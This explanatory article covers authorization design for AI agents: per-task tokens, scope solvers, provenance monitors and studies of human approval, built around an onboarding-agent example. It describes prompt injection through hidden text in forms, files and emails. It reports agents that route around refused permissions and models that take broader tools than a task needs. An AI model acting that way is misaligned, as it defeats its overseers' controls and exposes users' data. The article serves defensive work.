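The more than 600 responses have led to several publications. In August, NIST drew on them for *Back to the Future*, a post on credential sharing and other bad habits, such as running agents under local user accounts and relying too much on human approval. If people approve requests by reflex, their names in a log are weak evidence that anyone reviewed the requests. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a second post, followed on 27 October.

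The NCCoE has also published a summary of the comments on a new online resource hub, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The project's page now uses "SI", for Super Intelligence, where the concept paper used "AI". It lists the project as open for comments, with no fixed deadline.

According to Identiverse's notice for a session on 10 November, the demonstration was still only planned. Booth and colleagues intend it to produce a practice guide with detailed instructions and lessons from the laboratory. Companies deploying agents now can use the existing standards it will draw on, including OAuth, SPIFFE and SCIM, but must work out for themselves how to combine them.

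## Harm within granted permissions, and permissions set task by task

An AI agent with its own identity, a sponsor and a complete log can still use a legitimate permission in the wrong way. Suppose the onboarding agent searches the collaboration suite's directory and finds two people called Marta Lopes. It invites the wrong one, a contractor in sales, to the payments team's private channel. The suite allows the invitation because the token is genuine and covers invitations, and the agent's bot belongs to the channel. The contractor can now read months of messages about payments.

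A narrower role wouldn't have helped, because inviting people to that channel is the agent's job. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, concludes that agents can respect every permission boundary and still go beyond the task. Microsoft (2026) adds that agents chain actions across systems while no single person explicitly approves each step.

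### Reach across four systems

Steps that are each harmless can also cause harm together. Suppose the agent reads the names, start dates and managers of all five future starters in the HR system, then writes a friendly "Who is joining soon" document in the newcomers' folder, where Marta and other recent hires can read it. The document would reveal that one of the five is changing jobs before that person has told their current employer.

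The HR administrator had allowed the agent to read those fields so it could prepare accounts. The folder's owner had made the agent an editor because the folder contained only welcome material. Both decisions were sensible, but neither person considered what the agent could copy from one system to the other.

If *R* is the set of systems the agent can read and *W* the set it can write to, the number of routes from one system to another is:

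*|R| × |W| − |R ∩ W|*

An agent that can read and write in all four systems has 4 × 4 − 4 = 12 routes for copying data from one system to another. The subtraction excludes copying within a single system. If the agent can still read all four but write to only two, it has 4 × 2 − 2 = 6 routes.

The onboarding agent is close to the second case. In the HR system, it can only change a status from "pending" to "ready", and it builds sandboxes from a fixed template. If ordinary code also chooses the sandbox's name, the agent can write free text only on the GitHub welcome page and in the shared folder.

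| Data from | Into the welcome page | Into the shared folder |
|---|---|---|
| HR system | Future starters' details | Future starters' details |
| Cloud platform | Template settings | Template settings |
| GitHub | Same system | Unpublished edits to the page |
| Collaboration suite | Staff email addresses | Same system |

The count treats every route alike, but the table shows that the riskiest one runs from the HR system to the folder, because a person reviews each change to the welcome page and nobody checks the folder. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes a similar analysis for permissions spread across several agents, so that a company can find dangerous combinations before the agents run.

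The company can then ban a combination. In *Bounded Agents*, an authorization scope lists permitted resources (*R*), actions (*A*) and classes of data (*D*), and also pairs of actions that the agent may not combine (*X*). When one agent delegates to another, the scopes combine like this:

*(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)*

Permissions can therefore only shrink and bans can only accumulate. For example, the company could ban the onboarding agent from both reading an HR record and editing a file in the folder during the same run. The agent could still do its job, because it needs to share the folder with Marta, not edit it. But if the system treated sharing and editing as one action, "write to Drive", the ban would stop the agent from doing its job.

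Someone also has to think of each ban. An agent with 10 kinds of action has 45 possible pairs, which a person can review in an afternoon, but an agent with 100 has 4,950. Software with access to both calls also has to enforce the ban, because the HR system has no information about the folder.

### One identity for the whole job, or one per system

So far the company has given the onboarding agent a separate identity in each system. It could instead have given the agent one identity that all four systems accept, or split the job among four agents.

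| | One identity for everything | One per system, one agent | One per system, four agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stolen credential opens | Four systems | One system | One system |
| Text hidden in an HR form can influence actions in | Four systems | Four systems | The HR system, and others if the text is passed on |
| Routes open to any one agent | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Identities to review and remove | 1 | 4 | 4 |

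Separate accounts limit what a thief can do with one stolen credential, but not the agent's own mistakes, because the same model can use all four accounts in one run.

With four agents, the one that reads HR records would pass only Marta's name, start date, department and manager to the others. An attacker could still hide a short instruction in the name, so the software between the agents should reject names that are unusually long or contain odd characters. For steps that never vary, such as opening the standard sandbox, an ordinary program would be safer than another agent. The company should at least use such a program for the HR step, and it may already have one that limits the agent to a few Workday fields.

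### Why fixed roles fit agents poorly

Fixed roles suit the onboarding agent but not a general office assistant. If Ines asks the assistant why a supplier hasn't been paid, it may need her mail, the finance system or the supplier's contract, and it can't determine which until it starts looking. Zhou and Zhang describe the plan as incomplete when the user delegates authority.

Companies typically give an agent advance access to every tool its role might need, and it holds all of them during every task, according to Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*.

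A tight role can instead lack a permission that the task needs, so the system refuses the agent's request. The agent may then look for another way to reach the same result, which can be useful but can also defeat the purpose of the refusal. If it finds none, the task fails. Developers tend to respond by adding the missing permission, which then stays in place for tasks that don't need it.

Even a role that exactly fits the agent's plan can be too broad, because the plan may need more access than the task does. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that has to write a report. It could process approved records locally, or retrieve a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. The assistant may need every permission it requests for the second plan, but the first plan needs fewer and produces an equally good report. They recommend looking first for a plan that works within the permissions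 already granted.

Models don't reliably limit themselves to the access a task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 models chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes a test of ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, that also found substantial excess privilege.

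### A token for one task

Instead of giving an agent a standing role, a company can issue a token for each task. *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a detailed version. For Marta's invitation, the token could name:

- the onboarding agent, the action "invite" and the payments channel;
- the declared purpose and the current run;
- an expiry time and a budget of one call;
- actions that the agent must complete first, and actions that it may not combine.

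A policy engine signs the token. Before each call, a gateway checks that the token hasn't expired or been revoked, that its budget isn't used up, and that the agent, action and resource match. A leaked token would be nearly useless after the agent sent the invitation. But the agent could still invite the wrong person named Marta unless the token also specified whom to invite.

*Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes using the user's request to decide what to put in the token. If the user asks to "transfer a quarter of my Citi balance to Chase", the permitted amount depends on the balance, and a fixed OAuth scope can't express that dependence. Under this proposal, called PAuth, the request authorizes exactly the operations it implies, and no permission remains afterwards.

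*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) objects that a request can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended. The onboarding agent's scheduled runs are exposed to this because they start from a form a newcomer filled in. The company should therefore generate the tokens for these runs from a fixed template and never let a model work out the permissions from the form.

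Even when a permission decision is correct, the resulting token can also allow more than was decided. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the system issues a token for sending mail. The mail service validates the token correctly and would also deliver the summary to Bob.

CAPMAS, a 2026 system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, selects scopes by how well their meaning fits the task and puts them in tokens that agents can only narrow. If the first selection is too broad, the token's cryptography enforces that limit but can't correct it.

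Tests of *AIP*, the proposed identity protocol, show how well signed tokens enforce limits that have already been set. Its developer, Prakash, tried six kinds of attack 100 times each, such as using a tool outside the delegated scope or altering a token. AIP rejected all 600 attempts. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds, but not delegation beyond the permitted depth or delegation without a recorded purpose. In ten runs with a live model, AIP added an average of 2.35 milliseconds to tasks that took about 2.7 seconds. Prakash did not design AIP to stop an agent from using its permitted tools for harmful purposes.

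### An intermediary that holds the credentials

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, place a program between the agent and the user's applications. It works out the permissions and also keeps the credentials:

1. The agent submits its plan as a list of API calls.
2. MiniScope finds the least privileged set of OAuth scopes that covers the plan. It asks the user for any scope they haven't granted yet, and they can allow it once, for the session or always, or refuse.
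3. The agent receives a session token and sends it with each call.
4. MiniScope intercepts the call. If the granted scopes cover it, MiniScope adds the user's real credential and forwards the call.

The second step is harder than it looks because several scopes may permit the same call. In Google Calendar, this is true of 24 of the 37 API methods. MiniScope gives each scope *s* a cost *c(s)*, based on how many methods it opens, and chooses the set *S* that covers every call at the lowest total cost:

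*minimise Σ c(s) over all s in S*

Suppose scope X permits reading events and has a penalty of 3, scope Z permits reading settings and has a penalty of 4, and scope Y permits both and has a penalty of 5. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately gives X and Z, with a total penalty of 7, while Y alone covers both calls with a penalty of 5.

The result depends on how the company scores each set of permissions. If it counts the methods allowed, deleting a mailbox counts the same as listing its labels. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) also points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether more than one set can have the lowest score. If two sets tie, one may expose more sensitive data than the other.

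Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope with computer-generated requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. They also asked language models to choose the scopes. Commercial models from 2025 chose the least privileged set in 70–83% of cases and open models in 20–34%. The commercial models' choices were usually sufficient but often too broad. Using the solver, the researchers also found that six existing connectors had more access than they needed. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that gave access to 50 methods when 32 would have been enough.

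MiniScope treats the user's decisions as trusted and the agent's plan as untrusted. If an email leads the agent to add "delete all messages" to its plan, the user sees a request for deletion rights and can refuse, but this works only if they read the request. In a three-month simulation of Gmail use, between 18% and 60% of requests needed confirmation, depending on the type of user. MiniScope also does not guarantee protection against misuse within a granted scope, so an agent with permission to send mail can still send it to the wrong person.

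### A model trained to grant less

Another approach is to train the model that assigns permissions. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) does this for a main agent that delegates work to subagents. Its training data comes from Agent Skills, which are packages of instructions and files for particular jobs. The instructions describe each step and so indicate which tools and files it needs. A record of a successful run, by contrast, shows only what the agent used, which may be more than the job required.

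The researchers generated 4,413 example runs and kept the 2,871 that passed an automated review. They then trained two models and tested them on ClawArena-Team, a benchmark in which the main agent must choose each subagent's tools and files. The table gives the larger model's results beside those for MiniScope and AIP.

| | MiniScope | *AIP* | *From Procedures to Permissions* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Solver selects scopes for a plan | Signed tokens that only narrow | Training on step-by-step procedures |
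| Test | Generated requests for ten applications | 600 attacks and ten live runs | ClawArena-Team |
| Tasks completed | Not measured | Not measured | From 45.0% to 56.6% |
| Excess permissions | Models choosing scopes opened 1.03 to 2.19 times as many methods | Not measured | Precision of file permissions rose from 35.4% to 59.5% |
| Added delay | 1–6% | 2.35 ms, or 0.086% | Not measured |

The training results suggest that narrower permissions needn't reduce how much work an agent finishes. But the model also learned from examples of completed tasks, so better permissions may explain only part of the improvement. Even after training, roughly 40% of the file permissions it granted were unnecessary. A company could let such a model propose permissions, but the company would still need to set a fixed limit on what they can include.

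### A check on each action

Limiting an agent's tools doesn't control how it uses them. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found that common agent frameworks let developers choose which tools are available but don't authorize each call by default.

A simple check would prevent the onboarding agent's mistake with the two Martas. The run starts from an HR record with an employee number. Before each invitation, a program outside the model compares that number with the one in the invited person's directory entry, and refuses if they differ. The check reads no free text, so persuasive wording can't change its result. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of how agents handle authorization, supports using a program outside the model to enforce refusals like this.

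Many questions can't be answered by comparing employee numbers. If Ines asks the office assistant to "tidy up" a folder, no rule can settle whether she wants old drafts deleted. A second model can estimate this, but hidden text may mislead it too. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that nobody can verify intent because it has no formal definition. They want systems to report whether an action follows the rules and, separately, an estimate of whether the user wants it, labeled as uncertain.

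A check on one action can also miss what earlier actions did. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. A hidden instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, but the file contains more than the totals the user wanted to send.

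Their monitor records where each file came from. If the agent builds a new file *z* from inputs *z₁* to *zₖ*, the file inherits the full ancestry *L* of all of them:

*L(z) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)*

The monitor can therefore connect `report.csv` with the invoice rows. It classifies each proposed action as allowed, a violation or unknown, and the tested configuration blocks both violations and unknowns. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. For one agent, blocking cut the share of unsafe effects that went through from 43.3% to 5.0%, while disrupting legitimate work only slightly. The same method would catch the "Who is joining soon" document if the monitor covers every step and someone has written a rule barring HR data from the folder.

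### Human approval for irreversible steps

AWS recommends human review before high-risk changes, and warns against skipping it just because it adds delay. But people can approve only so many requests carefully. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approved nearly all its prompts, and people in the company's test missed most of the dangerous commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't explain what would happen. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

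Letting people set rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study of 113 people without a professional software background. Each supervised a simulated day in which an agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of them beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another relied on a model's review, and the third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

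The people with standing rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but they blocked less of the overreach than either other group, and 20.1 percentage points less than the group that reviewed each action. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which only postponed the decision. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through in their group.

Better prompts may help more. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions with four kinds of approval screen:

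| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Inputs, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last improvement, from the log to the stated consequence, may be due to chance. Even with the best screen, the volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, although they knew that judging requests was their task. An employee with other work to do would probably miss more.

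Companies should therefore also reduce the number of permission prompts. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that commercial agents often offer only one alternative, a model that reviews actions, and that users have little control over this model. A sandbox is another option where the work allows it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that automatically approving commands inside a sandbox cut prompts by 84%, though this is safe only if the sandbox is configured correctly.

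The onboarding agent would need about 50 approvals a year, one for each newcomer. Clara, its sponsor, could approve the whole plan on a screen that reads "Marta Lopes, who joins payments on Monday, will be able to read the team's source code and past messages". If the agent later changed the person, team or channel, it would have to ask again.

Bhatia and Neuman warn that a correct refusal can also do harm. In their example, an agent pays a deposit on a flat, and the letting agency's agent then demands the user's full bank history. A security monitor rightly stops the process, but the user loses the deposit without a chance to negotiate. Bhatia and Neuman propose that a permission token should include the action that would undo or compensate for a step, and that systems should require more certainty before irreversible steps.

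The onboarding agent could face a smaller version of this problem if it created Marta's sandbox but GitHub then rejected its request to add her to the team. Its software should notify Clara, who can finish the job by hand or have an administrator delete the sandbox. If the agent invites the wrong Marta to a private channel, however, an administrator can remove her within minutes but can't undo what she has read, so Clara has to approve the invitation before the agent sends it.
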